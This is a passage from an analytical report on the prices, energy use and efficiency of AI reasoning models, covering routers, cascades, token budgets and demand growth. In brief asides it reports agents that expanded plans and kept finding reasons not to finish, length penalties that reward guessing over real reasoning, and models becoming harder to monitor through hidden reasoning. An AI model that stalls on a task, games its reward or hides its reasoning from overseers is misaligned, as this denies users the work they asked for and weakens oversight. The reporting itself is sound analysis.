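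Input matters this much because five of the nine tests in the current index use agents, which reread their history at every step. Across the whole index, Claude Fable 5.2 processed 28.3 billion input tokens and generated 275 million output tokens. The output would cost $11,000 at list prices. The input would cost another $5,660 if all of it came from the cache. If more than about 2.4% of the input were uncached, the input would cost more than the output, including all the reasoning.

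### What higher effort buys

The blog post *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* uses Artificial Analysis data to compare the effort levels of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The last column of the table shows each increase in cost divided by the increase in score.

| Effort | Score | Cost per task | Cost of each extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 51 | $0.18 | – |
| Medium | 56 | $0.29 | 2 cents |
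| High | 57 | $0.43 | 14 cents |
| Extra high | 59 | $0.63 | 10 cents |
| Max | 61 | $0.95 | 16 cents |

Max effort costs 5.3 times as much as low effort, and half of the improvement in score comes from the first 11 cents. Spending more does not always produce a result. When the blog's author tried Ultra, a setting that can split a coding task among several agents, the agents sometimes expanded the plan and kept finding reasons not to finish.

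Costs vary by a similar amount in newer models. In October, Artificial Analysis put the cost of GPT-6 Astra at $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at max, about four times as much. It reports $4.47 per task for Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort, and that model's cost varies up to 2.9-fold between effort levels. On an earlier version of the index, the same model's output tokens varied 11-fold. Cost probably varies less than output because an agent has to read files and tool results even at low effort.

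Effort also complicates the choice between models. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 in three sizes, which from cheapest to most expensive were Luna, Terra and Sol. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for each of Terra's effort levels, some level of Luna or Sol scored higher at no extra cost or matched its score for less.

OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* argues that customers should judge a model by the cost of the whole task, including retries and review. By that measure, an expensive model may be the better choice for a routine request if it gets the answer right the first time. OpenAI profits from selling expensive models, but its argument holds where people check the results. A reviewer who costs $60 an hour costs $1 a minute, which is five times the price of a 5,000-token answer from GPT-6.2 Astra. Extra reasoning is worth buying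 if it saves a minute of checking, but it wastes money on questions the model would have answered correctly without it.

### Falling prices for the same result

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year.

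In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's index score at about 15% of the cost per task, less than three months after Astra's release. A 13-fold annual decline would have cut the cost by only about 40% in that time.

Sol's lower token prices could account for most or all of this saving. Its input and output prices are a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's, and its cached-token price is a tenth. If both models used the same number of each type of token, Sol would cost between 10% and 20% as much. The 15% figure therefore doesn't show that Sol reasons more briefly or uses 85% less energy. Sol may well be a smaller model that needs less energy per token, but OpenAI has not published its size.

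The two models also differ in how well they do some tasks. On Artificial Analysis' separate index of coding agents, GPT-6.1 Sol scored two points below GPT-6 Astra in September, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below GPT-6.1 Sol in November.

### Rising spending per user

When the cost of a given result falls, a customer's bill falls only if the customer keeps asking for the same result. Many instead move to stronger models and give them longer tasks. In July, Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported growing concern among business customers about expensive AI bills. Anthropic presented Claude Opus 5's effort setting as a way to balance cost against capability.

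The highest published figure for ordinary staff use comes from OpenAI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company said its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would be $600,000 a year over 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so its actual cost is presumably lower.

Few other people use nearly as much. Even Hausfather's heavy use of coding agents would cost about $36 a day at Claude Fable 5.2's prices: $11 for cached tokens, $9 for output and $16 for the rest. The median OpenAI researcher's usage was worth more than 60 times as much.

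People with a flat subscription don't pay for each reasoning token, so the company bears the cost of long answers. OpenAI's listed rates for its chat models are $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6, which runs on GPT-6 Sol, and $50 for GPT-6 Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. Counting output alone, a $20 monthly subscription would cover about 6,700 GPT-6 answers of 300 tokens, but only 400 of 5,000 tokens, or 13 a day. With GPT-6 Pro, it would cover 80 of the longer answers. This helps explain why companies limit usage and reserve the highest effort levels for more expensive plans.

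### How much of the price is electricity

Oviedo and colleagues found a median of 3.91 Wh for a 5,000-token answer. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost 0.039 cents. GPT-6.2 Astra's price for such an answer is about 20 cents, so electricity would account for 0.2% of it. Even at 18 Wh, the University of Rhode Island's average for GPT-5, the share would be below 1%.

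Hausfather's estimate of energy use gives a similar result. His agents used about 3 kWh of electricity a day, which costs 30 cents, or 0.8% of the $36 that the tokens would cost at Claude Fable 5.2's prices.

Electricity is probably a larger share of the price for cheap models. The same 3.91 Wh would cost 16% of GPT-6 Luna's price, but that estimate is for models with more than 200 billion parameters, and Luna is presumably much smaller. Qwen 3 32B may be a better comparison. Its reasoning tokens used 0.312 joules each at the GPU, or about 0.62 joules after including the rest of the server and a PUE of 1.2. At that rate, electricity would be 3.5% of Luna's price.

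Estimates of energy use based on prices would therefore be far off. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the $40 that OpenAI charges for a million Astra output tokens would buy 400 kWh, about 500 times the energy that Oviedo and colleagues' median implies for that many tokens.

Relative prices are not much more reliable:

- GPT-6.2 Astra's output costs 80 times as much as GPT-6 Luna's. Sustainable AI Group estimated that larger commercial models use nearly four times as much energy as lighter ones on average, though the gap between two particular models can exceed 30-fold.
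- OpenAI and Anthropic charge five times as much for output as for fresh input on these models. In Cho and colleagues' tests on a lightly loaded server, an output token used about 100 times as much energy as a fresh input token.
- A cached token now costs 5% as much as a fresh one with GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.5% with Claude Fable 5.2. If Hausfather had based his energy estimate on the 2.5% ratio instead of 10%, it would have been about 90 kWh rather than 170, although the same machines had done the same work.

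Prices are more useful for comparing answers of different lengths from one model, because the output charge rises with the number of tokens. But they do not reflect the higher energy use per token in long answers.

### What long answers cost the provider

Hardware is a much larger expense than electricity. As an illustration, suppose a B200 costs its operator $4 an hour, including its share of the server, the building and the power. The chip and its supporting equipment draw about 1,700 watts, or roughly 2 kW at a PUE of 1.2. An hour's electricity then costs 20 cents, or 5% of the total.

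Long answers take more time on this hardware per token than short ones. At full power, a B200 running Qwen 3 32B could complete about 38,000 chat responses or 1,640 reasoning responses an hour. The table shows what the operator would earn from output at Luna's price of 50 cents per million tokens.

| | Chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost per response | 0.011 cents | 0.24 cents |
| Revenue per response | 0.031 cents | 0.35 cents |
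| Revenue per chip-hour | $11.90 | $5.80 |
| Revenue per chip-hour, busy half the time | $5.90 | $2.90 |

If all output tokens have the same price, the operator earns half as much per hour from reasoning as from chat, because the chip produces only half as many tokens. If the chip is busy only half the time, revenue from chat still covers the $4 cost, but revenue from reasoning does not. The operator could set the price high enough to cover long answers, which would make short ones more profitable, or charge extra for length.

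Outsiders can't calculate profit margins for closed models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models or what it costs to serve them. OpenAI's discounts give a rough clue, since it sells GPT-6.2 Astra at half price to customers who can wait for a batch. If OpenAI doesn't lose money on those batch requests, the standard price is at least twice the cost of answering them. Urgent requests cost more to run, so the profit on them may be less than half the standard price.

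## Trials of routing and shorter thinking

Reasoning improves some answers far more than others, so a service can save energy by using it only where it helps. *When to Reason* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites Wilhelm and colleagues, who found that step-by-step reasoning can use up to 150 times as much energy with little benefit on knowledge questions. It also cites a review that found gains mainly in mathematics and logic. Routing tries to identify the questions that benefit from reasoning. A service can also shorten the reasoning.

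### How a router chooses

A router is a small program that processes each request before any large model does. *GreenServ* (Ziller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) describes one that chooses among 16 open models.

The router first computes three features of the request: the type of task, which of three groups of similar requests it belongs to, and how hard the text is to read. A formula calculates readability from words per sentence and syllables per word. The type of task was the most useful feature. Readability is a poor guide to difficulty because a short, plain sentence can state a very hard problem.

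From these features the router predicts a score for each model:

**score = (1 − λ) × accuracy − λ × energy**

The operator sets λ between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to energy. The router predicts a score for each model, adds a bonus for models it has little data on, and picks the model with the highest total. It then measures the answer's accuracy and the energy used to produce it, and updates its predictions. In the tests it could check every answer against a known solution, but users of a real service rarely supply one.

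A router that only switches reasoning on or off can use a threshold. If it estimates a 90% chance that an answer without reasoning will be good enough, the request skips reasoning at a threshold of 80% but not at 95%.

A router that sends an easy question to the reasoning mode wastes energy and time, but the user still gets a good answer. Sending a hard question to the ordinary mode saves energy, but the answer may be wrong. If the user notices and asks again with reasoning on, the service uses energy for both answers.

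### Trying the cheap model first

A cascade runs a cheap model on every request, scores the answer, and passes the request to a stronger model if the score is too low. This bases the decision on an actual answer, whereas a router has to predict from the question alone which model is needed. But when a request is passed on, both models use energy and the user waits for both.

FrugalGPT, an early example published by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou in 2023, learned which commercial models to call for each question. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that it cut costs by up to 98%. RouteLLM, from 2024, chose between a weaker and a stronger model before either had answered. It learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers, and Ziller and colleagues put its savings at up to 70%. Both figures are for money, and both systems chose between models rather than reasoning modes.

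### When routing breaks even

Let the energy of an ordinary answer, before the operator adds a router, be 1. If the service reasons about a share p of requests at a multiplier of m, and each remaining answer uses s, then

**average energy = (1 − p) × s + p × m + r**

where r is the energy the router itself uses per request. If the router also sends easy requests to a smaller model, s is below 1.

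The table uses m = 13, the ratio of Oviedo and colleagues' median for long queries to their median for ordinary ones, and leaves out r. The last column shows how much energy the operator would have to save on each ordinary answer to bring the average back to 1.

| Share of requests with reasoning | Average energy (s = 1) | Saving against always reasoning | Saving needed on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
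| 1% | 1.12 | 91% | 12% |
| 5% | 1.60 | 88% | 63% |
| 7.7% | 1.92 | 85% | 100% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 83% | impossible |
| 25% | 4.00 | 69% | impossible |

Routing 10% of requests to reasoning uses 83% less energy than reasoning about every request, but more than twice as much as reasoning about none. Once p exceeds 1/m, or 7.7% here, the reasoned requests alone use more energy than the whole service did before, so total use rises however much is saved on the easy ones. Oviedo and colleagues found a similar increase when they simulated a fleet answering a billion queries a day. Making 10% of the queries long raised its energy use from 0.7 to 1.7 GWh a day, or about 2.4-fold.

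The break-even share depends heavily on the task. With the multipliers that *Where Does the Energy Go?* measured, it is 57% for AIME problems and 83% for MATH-500. But a router could save little energy on these tasks, since turning reasoning off for every problem would cut energy use by only 43% for AIME and 17% for MATH-500.

A cascade runs the low-energy model on every request, so its average energy per request is s + p × m, plus the energy for scoring the answers. With s = 1, m = 13 and p = 10%, the average is 2.3 instead of 2.2, so the wasted first attempts add little. With the AIME multiplier of 1.76 and half the requests passed on to reasoning, the average is 1.88, which is more than the 1.76 for using reasoning on every request from the start.

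### Adding wrong choices

Suppose a share h of requests needs reasoning. The router misses a fraction a of these, and it sends a fraction b of the others to reasoning unnecessarily. Then

**p = h × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × b**

If users repeat every missed request with reasoning on, that adds h × a × m to the average.

Suppose 10% of requests need reasoning (h), and the router misses 20% of those (a) and sends 10% of the others to reasoning unnecessarily (b). The service then uses reasoning for about 17% of requests, more than half of which didn't need it. If a request answered without reasoning counts as 1, the average is 3.04, or 3.30 if the missed requests are repeated with reasoning, compared with 2.20 for a perfect router.

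Unnecessary reasoning has the largest effect on energy use because easy requests are much more common than hard ones. Halving b to 5% lowers the average from 3.30 to 2.76. Halving a instead lowers it only to 3.29, because the service still reasons about the hard questions, either at once or after a complaint. An operator who looks only at energy therefore has little reason to reduce the missed cases, although these are the ones that give users bad answers.

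### What the router itself uses

The router itself uses little energy. Ziller and colleagues' router takes about 7 to 8 milliseconds per request. Even if it kept a 1,000-watt machine fully busy for that time, it would use about 0.002 Wh, less than 1% of an ordinary answer's 0.31 Wh. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026), from the project behind vLLM's router, sets a design rule that a router should not need its own GPU.

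Splitting the traffic can use much more energy. *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) found that a lightly loaded GPU used roughly 30 times as much energy per output token as a full one. If a router divides requests between two models on separate, half-empty machines, each token may use more energy than before, which raises both s and m. A large company can move machines from one model to the other as demand changes, but a small operator with one server per model can't. Turning reasoning on and off within a single model avoids the split.

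Switching models in the middle of a conversation also forces the server to process all the earlier messages again, because the new model has no KV cache for them.

### Trials that measured tokens or energy

Wang, Zhu and colleagues built a router for vLLM that turns reasoning on only for some requests. A small language model, which can run on an ordinary processor, classifies each request by intent. They tested the router with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects.

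| | Without the router | With the router |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per question | 1,722 | 888 |
| Time per question | 24.8 s | 13.1 s |
| Accuracy | 48.3% | 58.6% |

They did not measure energy. Tokens and time both fell by nearly half on the same hardware, so energy probably fell by something similar.

The test overstates how well the router works, however, because the subjects were unusually easy for its classifier to recognise. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained the classifier on about 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions, roughly as many as the test contains. The gain in accuracy is also hard to explain, because skipping some of the reasoning should not by itself improve the answers so much. They ran the model without the router in six ways, some with reasoning off, and the figures used for comparison may be averages of these runs. If so, the saving compared with always reasoning is unknown. Results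 were mixed in mathematics and biology, and engineering and computer science remained difficult.

Ziller and colleagues measured their router's energy use by recording the power draw of one A100 GPU while running 2,500 questions from five tests. The router used about 165 Wh in total, which was 31% less than choosing among the 16 models at random, 64% less than always using the largest model and 77% less than always using the most accurate one.

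The 64% saving is less impressive than it sounds, because the largest model, Yi-34B, was also weak. It scored 0.39 on a scale adjusted for each test's difficulty, compared with 0.65 for the router and 0.51 for random choice. The server also handled only one request at a time. At two bytes per parameter, the 16 models need about 280 GB, more than three times the A100's memory, so the server has to keep loading models as the router changes its choice. The energy figures seem to leave out this loading. None of the 16 was a reasoning model, so the trial shows what a router can save through s, but not through p or m.

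### Commercial routers against random choice

Picking at random from 16 models is an easy standard to beat, since most of them are poor choices for any given question. Wang, White and colleagues (2026) used a harder standard in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*. They tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions, including coding, mathematics and office work. For each router, they calculated the accuracy, at the same average price, of a random choice between just two models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at high effort.

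Every router scored 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points below random choice. The difference was within the margin of error only for vLLM's router, which Wang, White and colleagues had fitted to their own training questions.

They identify several reasons:

- The routers' choices had little to do with how hard a question was.
- Most routers sent nearly all the questions from one source, such as a particular mathematics test, to the same model.
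- Many spread requests over models that were neither the cheapest nor the best for their price.
- In five settings, questions that needed long answers tended to go to cheaper models, although such questions are usually harder.

The way developers evaluate routers encourages some of this. They usually aim for the most accuracy at a given cost, and the hardest questions are a bad place to spend money. In a standard statistical model of test results, a strong model's advantage over a weak one is

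**advantage = σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)**

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' abilities, d is the difficulty of the question, and σ converts each difference into a probability. With abilities of 2 and 0, the advantage is 46 percentage points at a difficulty of 1 but only 4 points at a difficulty of 5, where both models nearly always fail.

Wang, White and colleagues found the same pattern when they sent only a fifth of the questions to the strong model. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher when they sent it moderately hard questions than when they sent it the hardest. Sending it the questions with the shortest answers cost 1.5% as much as sending it the hardest, and accuracy was only 1.6 points lower.

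Wang, White and colleagues measured price, not energy, but the same incentive would apply to energy because long answers increase both. A router tuned for accuracy per watt-hour would tend not to use reasoning on the hardest questions. The researchers think users would rather have the stronger model try, even if it will probably fail, though they admit this is a judgement.

They also built a router that avoids these faults, but it was no more accurate than random choice at the same price. One reason is that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 1.6 points below Opus 5 while costing 96% less, which left the router little to gain. They found that difficulty was hard to predict from the question alone, and that ten times as much training data did not help on unfamiliar kinds of question.

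A random router uses reasoning on the same share of requests as a skilled one, so it has the same p in the formula above. If skilled routing is no more accurate than random routing, nearly all of the saving comes from using the expensive model less often and from having a good cheap one. The result may not fully apply to reasoning modes, because these tests compared models at fixed effort levels and every question came from a benchmark.

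Two other comparisons, which covered cost rather than energy, support the main finding. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested routing methods with 33 models and 21 sets of questions. Most methods performed about equally well, and several, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All the methods fell far short of a perfect router. *RouterArena* (2025) compared 12 routers and found that they use cheap models too rarely.

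### GPT-5's router

The largest public trial of routing between reasoning modes began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), a router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on how often users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred, and whether answers were correct.

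Three days later, Altman gave figures for its effect, which Willison (2025) quotes. The share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

These are shares of users, but the formula uses shares of requests. If all free users sent the same number of messages, and ChatGPT reasoned about one in ten messages from the 7% who used reasoning, p would be 0.7% and average energy would be 1.08 times that of a service without reasoning. If it reasoned about all their messages, that multiple would be 1.84. For Plus subscribers, the same assumptions give 1.29 and 3.88. OpenAI hasn't published the number of requests, so the true increase could lie anywhere in these ranges, or outside them if heavier users turn to reasoning more often.

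In this case the router increased the use of reasoning. Before GPT-5, people had to select a reasoning model, and almost no free users ever did. A router saves energy when a service would otherwise use reasoning for every query, but ChatGPT's free service had used almost none. Other changes may have offset part of the increase. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with reasoning did better than o3 with 50% to 80% fewer output tokens.

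Many users disliked the router. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that users complained it was opaque and unreliable, and suspected OpenAI of using it to steer expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI soon added manual settings alongside the automatic one.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They now got the fast model unless they selected Thinking from a menu. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI told WIRED these users preferred the standard chat experience. The article also points to the expense of sending more requests to costly models. The change also removed a safety feature that sent messages showing signs of distress to models better suited to handle them.

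Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router longer. Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), a copy of an OpenAI notice, shows that OpenAI moved automatic switching into a settings menu in March. In September, OpenAI removed the option for them too.

### Choosing effort by hand

In August 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider to control how much ChatGPT reasons, and announced a "Think" button for free and Go users. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* notes that the button makes the small GPT-5.6 Luna reason longer rather than switching to a stronger model. A free user's reasoned answer therefore probably uses much less energy than a subscriber's, though OpenAI has published no energy figures for either.

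According to the article, five levels of effort are also unlikely to help people who largely ignored the old choice of models. Altman's figures give this some support, at least for free users. If most people never change the setting, the default largely determines how much energy the service uses.

Some of the switching between quick answers and reasoning now also happens inside a single model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it already planned to combine its fast and reasoning models into one, and by November 2025 its GPT-5.1 Instant reasoned briefly about harder questions. Claude models can also skip reasoning on simple requests. This avoids dividing traffic between models, but outsiders can no longer count how many requests involve reasoning without knowing how long the answers are.

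### Shortening the chain

Shorter reasoning lowers m, which can save more energy than any cut to ordinary answers. At m = 13 and p = 10%, reasoned answers account for 59% of the energy. Halving the energy of every ordinary answer lowers the average from 2.20 to 1.75, while halving the energy of every reasoned answer lowers it to 1.55. Halving the energy of reasoned answers also doubles the break-even share, from 7.7% to 15.4%.

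The crudest method is a token budget, which ends the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens. If the model hasn't reached an answer by then, the system can return nothing or have the model answer from what it has written so far. Hariri and colleagues describe more flexible controllers that decide during the reasoning whether to continue, add an instruction or stop. They distinguish stopping a model while it is writing, which saves computation, from selecting among completed answers, which does not. Jin and colleagues' 14% saving relied on hindsight that an operator setting a fixed limit doesn't have.

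Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason more briefly, by subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward for a correct answer. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, a correct answer reached in 2,000 tokens earns 0.9 and one reached in 8,000 earns 0.6, so the model learns to leave out needless steps.

The penalty can also teach a model to stop reasoning too soon. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, and a hard question has a 50% chance of a correct answer after 8,000 tokens and a 20% chance after 1,000. The expected reward is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10 for the long attempt and 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 for the quick guess, so training favours the guess. As with routers, a simple length penalty saves the most tokens on questions that most need reasoning.

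OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with o3 suggests how much shorter reasoning can get without losing accuracy. If energy fell in proportion to the tokens, a multiplier of 13 would drop to between 2.6 and 6.5. However, OpenAI published token counts rather than energy use, and it did not say how much of the reduction came from training for shorter reasoning and how much from a better model.

Shorter reasoning can make a model harder to monitor, because people use its written reasoning to check what it is doing. Energy figures don't measure this drawback. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from users saves no energy, since the model still generates every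 token.

### Sampling until the answers agree

A system that samples several answers and takes a vote can save energy by stopping early. If the first three answers agree, five more will rarely change the result. Earlier methods base the decision to stop only on the answers. *ATEST* (Kashaniyan and Jannesari, 2026) also accounts for how much energy another sample would use at that moment.

ATEST starts with one answer and can go on to three, four, six and then eight. Before each step it estimates how much more certain the vote would become and how much energy the new samples would need. It continues if

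**gain in certainty ÷ energy of the next step ≥ a fixed minimum**

and if enough energy remains in an overall budget. If three answers to a mathematics question are 42, 42 and 40, ATEST might take a fourth sample on an idle GPU and return 42 straight away on a busy one.

Kashaniyan and Jannesari report that the same four samples used up to 4.1 times as much energy on a busy GPU. For a school arithmetic question from GSM8K, energy use rose from 122 to 456 joules. Busy servers normally use less energy per token, because each reading of the weights serves several requests. In this test, however, the samples competed with unrelated calculations for the GPU. The 4.1-fold figure overstates how much extra electricity the samples caused, because Kashaniyan and Jannesari counted all the energy the GPU used while each sample ran, including energy for the other calculations.

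ATEST was run with Phi-3-mini on an A100, using 500 questions from each of four tests. The table compares it with a system that always takes four samples. Both had the same energy budget, and any question a system refused for lack of energy counted as wrong.

| Joules per correct answer | Four samples, changing load | ATEST, changing load | Four samples, steady load | ATEST, steady load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
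| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 312 | 192 | 177 | 191 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 601 | 371 | 357 | 415 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 25.1 | 19.4 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 17.8 | 16.2 | 10.5 | 11.2 |

ATEST did better on all four tests when the load changed and worse on all four when it was steady. Under changing load, the four-sample system refused 52% of the GSM8K questions because they didn't fit the budget, while ATEST answered every one. Overall accuracy was 36% for the four-sample system and 63% for ATEST. But the four-sample system was right on about 76% of the questions it did answer, so ATEST scored higher only because it answered more questions.

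A second version of ATEST fixes the number of samples in advance, based on earlier measurements. On an idle GPU, it averaged 3.45 samples and 124 joules per GSM8K question and got 68% right. The step-by-step version averaged 2.09 samples and used about half the energy, 61 joules, but got 60% right. The accuracy gap is uncertain because this comparison covered only 125 questions.

Taking the earlier measurements for the second version used 7.16 megajoules (about 2 kWh), far more than either version used to answer the 2,000 test questions. That would be only about 7 joules per question if spread over a million questions. The step-by-step version avoids this energy use but generates its samples in several small batches. On GSM8K, its slowest 5% of questions took at least 1.08 seconds, compared with 0.51 seconds for the version that generates all its samples together.

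## Whether efficiency gains keep up with total demand

Routing and shorter reasoning reduce the energy an average request uses, but total electricity use also depends on how many requests people and programs send. Modest efficiency gains could cancel the extra energy of reasoning if the number of requests stayed the same, but use has been growing many times over.

### A billion queries a day

Oviedo and colleagues simulated a fleet that serves a billion queries a day. It uses 0.73 GWh a day if all the queries are ordinary and 1.7 GWh if 10% of them are long. Efficiency gains of 1.5 to 3 times would cut the higher figure to 0.8 GWh, offsetting most of the increase.

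These totals imply an average of 0.73 Wh for an ordinary query and about 10 Wh for a long one, including the energy used by idle machines and networking. Both averages are well above the medians, mainly because a few answers are very long. Long queries make up a tenth of the requests but use about 60% of the energy.

At 0.8 GWh, reasoning still accounts for most of the fleet's energy use. With the same efficiency gains, a fleet with no long queries would use 0.33 GWh, so the long queries make the total about 2.4 times as large with or without the gains.

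### Where an 8- to 20-fold gain would come from

Oviedo and colleagues think that combining improvements at three levels could bring much larger gains, of 8 to 20 times, in the next generation of models or hardware. The last column of the table shows how the improvements at each level alone would change the energy use of the median ordinary query, which is now 0.31 Wh.

| Level | Assumed gain | Examples | Ordinary query |
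|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.5 to 10 times | Small models trained to imitate large ones use 5 to 10 times less energy; Llama-Nemotron writes 1.9 to 4 times as many tokens per second as DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 Wh |
| Serving | 1.5 to 5 times | Separate machines for prefill and decode raise output 1.4 to 2.3 times; speculative decoding raises it 2 to 3 times | 0.11 Wh |
| Hardware and data centre | 1.5 to 2.5 times | Blackwell chips do 47% to 82% more arithmetic per watt than the H100; liquid cooling saves 15% to 20% | 0.16 Wh |

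Other researchers and companies measured many of the individual gains, but often as speed, computation or price rather than electricity. In an industry benchmark, for example, a B200 produced 2.8 to 3.4 times as many tokens per second as an H100, but it also draws more power. Some gains on the list are expected rather than measured, such as the 1.5 to 3 times faster models that could come from storing numbers in fewer than 8 bits, which only helps if the models remain accurate.

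The combined figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured all the gains together. The low end is 1.5 × 2 × 2.5 = 7.5, which Oviedo and colleagues round up to 8, and the high end is 2 × 2.5 × 4 = 20. They avoided multiplying the best results at every level because the improvements overlap. Some overlap may remain. For example, speculative decoding can increase energy use in large batches. The list also includes routing and shorter reasoning, which save energy by reducing the number of tokens, so their savings don't fit a scenario that fixes the share and length of the long answers.

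Oviedo and colleagues compare their range with Google's 33-fold reduction, but that figure applies only to the median prompt. Individual engineering projects give much smaller gains. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reported that rewriting low-level chip code helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and that other experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient.

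### More queries and longer ones

The table extends the scenario to more queries and a larger share of long ones. "Conservative gains" means the roughly twofold efficiency improvement used to calculate the 0.8 GWh result.

| Queries a day | Long queries | GWh a day, no gains | GWh a day, conservative gains | GWh a day, 8-fold gain | Gain needed to return to 0.73 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | none | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.09 | – |
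| 1 billion | 10% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.3 times |
| 1 billion | 30% | 3.6 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 5 times |
| 3 billion | 10% | 5.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 7 times |
| 3 billion | 30% | 10.9 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 15 times |

If 30% of queries are long, conservative efficiency gains only bring the fleet's energy use back to 1.7 GWh, the same as if 10% were long and there were no gains. An 8-fold gain would more than offset either a rise in long queries to 30% or a tripling of total queries, but not both. Three billion queries a day is a plausible assumption, since ChatGPT alone was already receiving 2.5 billion in July 2025.

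The scenario also leaves out the extra work that coding agents do. Hausfather estimates that one prompt to his agents uses 150 Wh. If 1% of a billion daily requests used that much, they would add 1.5 GWh a day, nearly as much as the whole fleet uses when 10% of queries are long.

### How fast use is growing

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public study of usage. It covers records of more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Reasoning models' share of tokens rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to more than half by November.

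That share counts every token a reasoning model handles, including the prompt. By late 2025, the average request had over 6,000 prompt tokens and about 400 output tokens, so reasoning tokens can't have been more than about 6% of the total. Output per request rose from about 150 tokens, an increase Aubakirova and colleagues attribute mostly to reasoning. Prompts grew even faster, from about 1,500 tokens, mainly because of programming.

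Oviedo and colleagues cite this study to support their 10% share for long queries, but the evidence is weak. Their mix of queries would average about 1,100 output tokens, nearly three times the OpenRouter figure, and they assume prompts of only 500 tokens. OpenRouter's requests probably include many single agent steps, which have long inputs and short outputs.

*The State of AI*, a study by the investment firm a16z and OpenRouter, reports that OpenRouter has grown from roughly 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion. The platform handles only a small part of all AI use. At Couch's energy rates with no caching, 100 trillion tokens in OpenRouter's mix would take about 50 GWh a year, compared with 620 GWh for the simulated fleet with 10% long queries.

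In May 2025, Google said it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, about 50 times as many as a year earlier. The energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold over the same year. If energy per token had fallen as much, electricity use would still have risen by about half. This comparison is rough because the tokens came from many products besides the Gemini app.

### How much electricity goes to reasoning

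Koomey and Masanet's *Understanding AI Energy Use* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, up from about 1% in 2020 according to another study. It also cites the agency's estimate that servers with AI chips accounted for about 15% of data centres' 2024 electricity use. AI servers therefore used roughly 0.2% of the world's electricity that year.

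Reasoning modes can explain almost none of the growth up to 2024, because OpenAI did not release a preview of o1 until September of that year, or the full version until December.

More recent figures cover all data centres, including those used for video streaming, cloud storage and business software. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports that EPRI, an American electricity research institute, puts them at roughly 5% of US electricity in 2025 and expects 9% to 17% by 2030. Hausfather, in The Climate Brink, cites estimates of around 12% by 2030 for AI data centres alone, which is within EPRI's range for all data centres.

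None of these totals separates training from answering requests, let alone reasoning from ordinary answers. Comparing the electricity that new chips could use with an estimate for queries suggests how much is unknown. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) reports that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024. If they all ran in servers like those in the fleet simulation, at 70% of maximum power, they would use about 29 TWh a year. Ten billion queries a day, with 10% of them long and no efficiency gains, would use 6.2 TWh a year.

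The rest could go to training, experiments, image and video generation, agents or idle machines. The simulation may also underestimate the energy of each query. Only the companies that run the chips could say how much each contributes.

### Forecasts that failed

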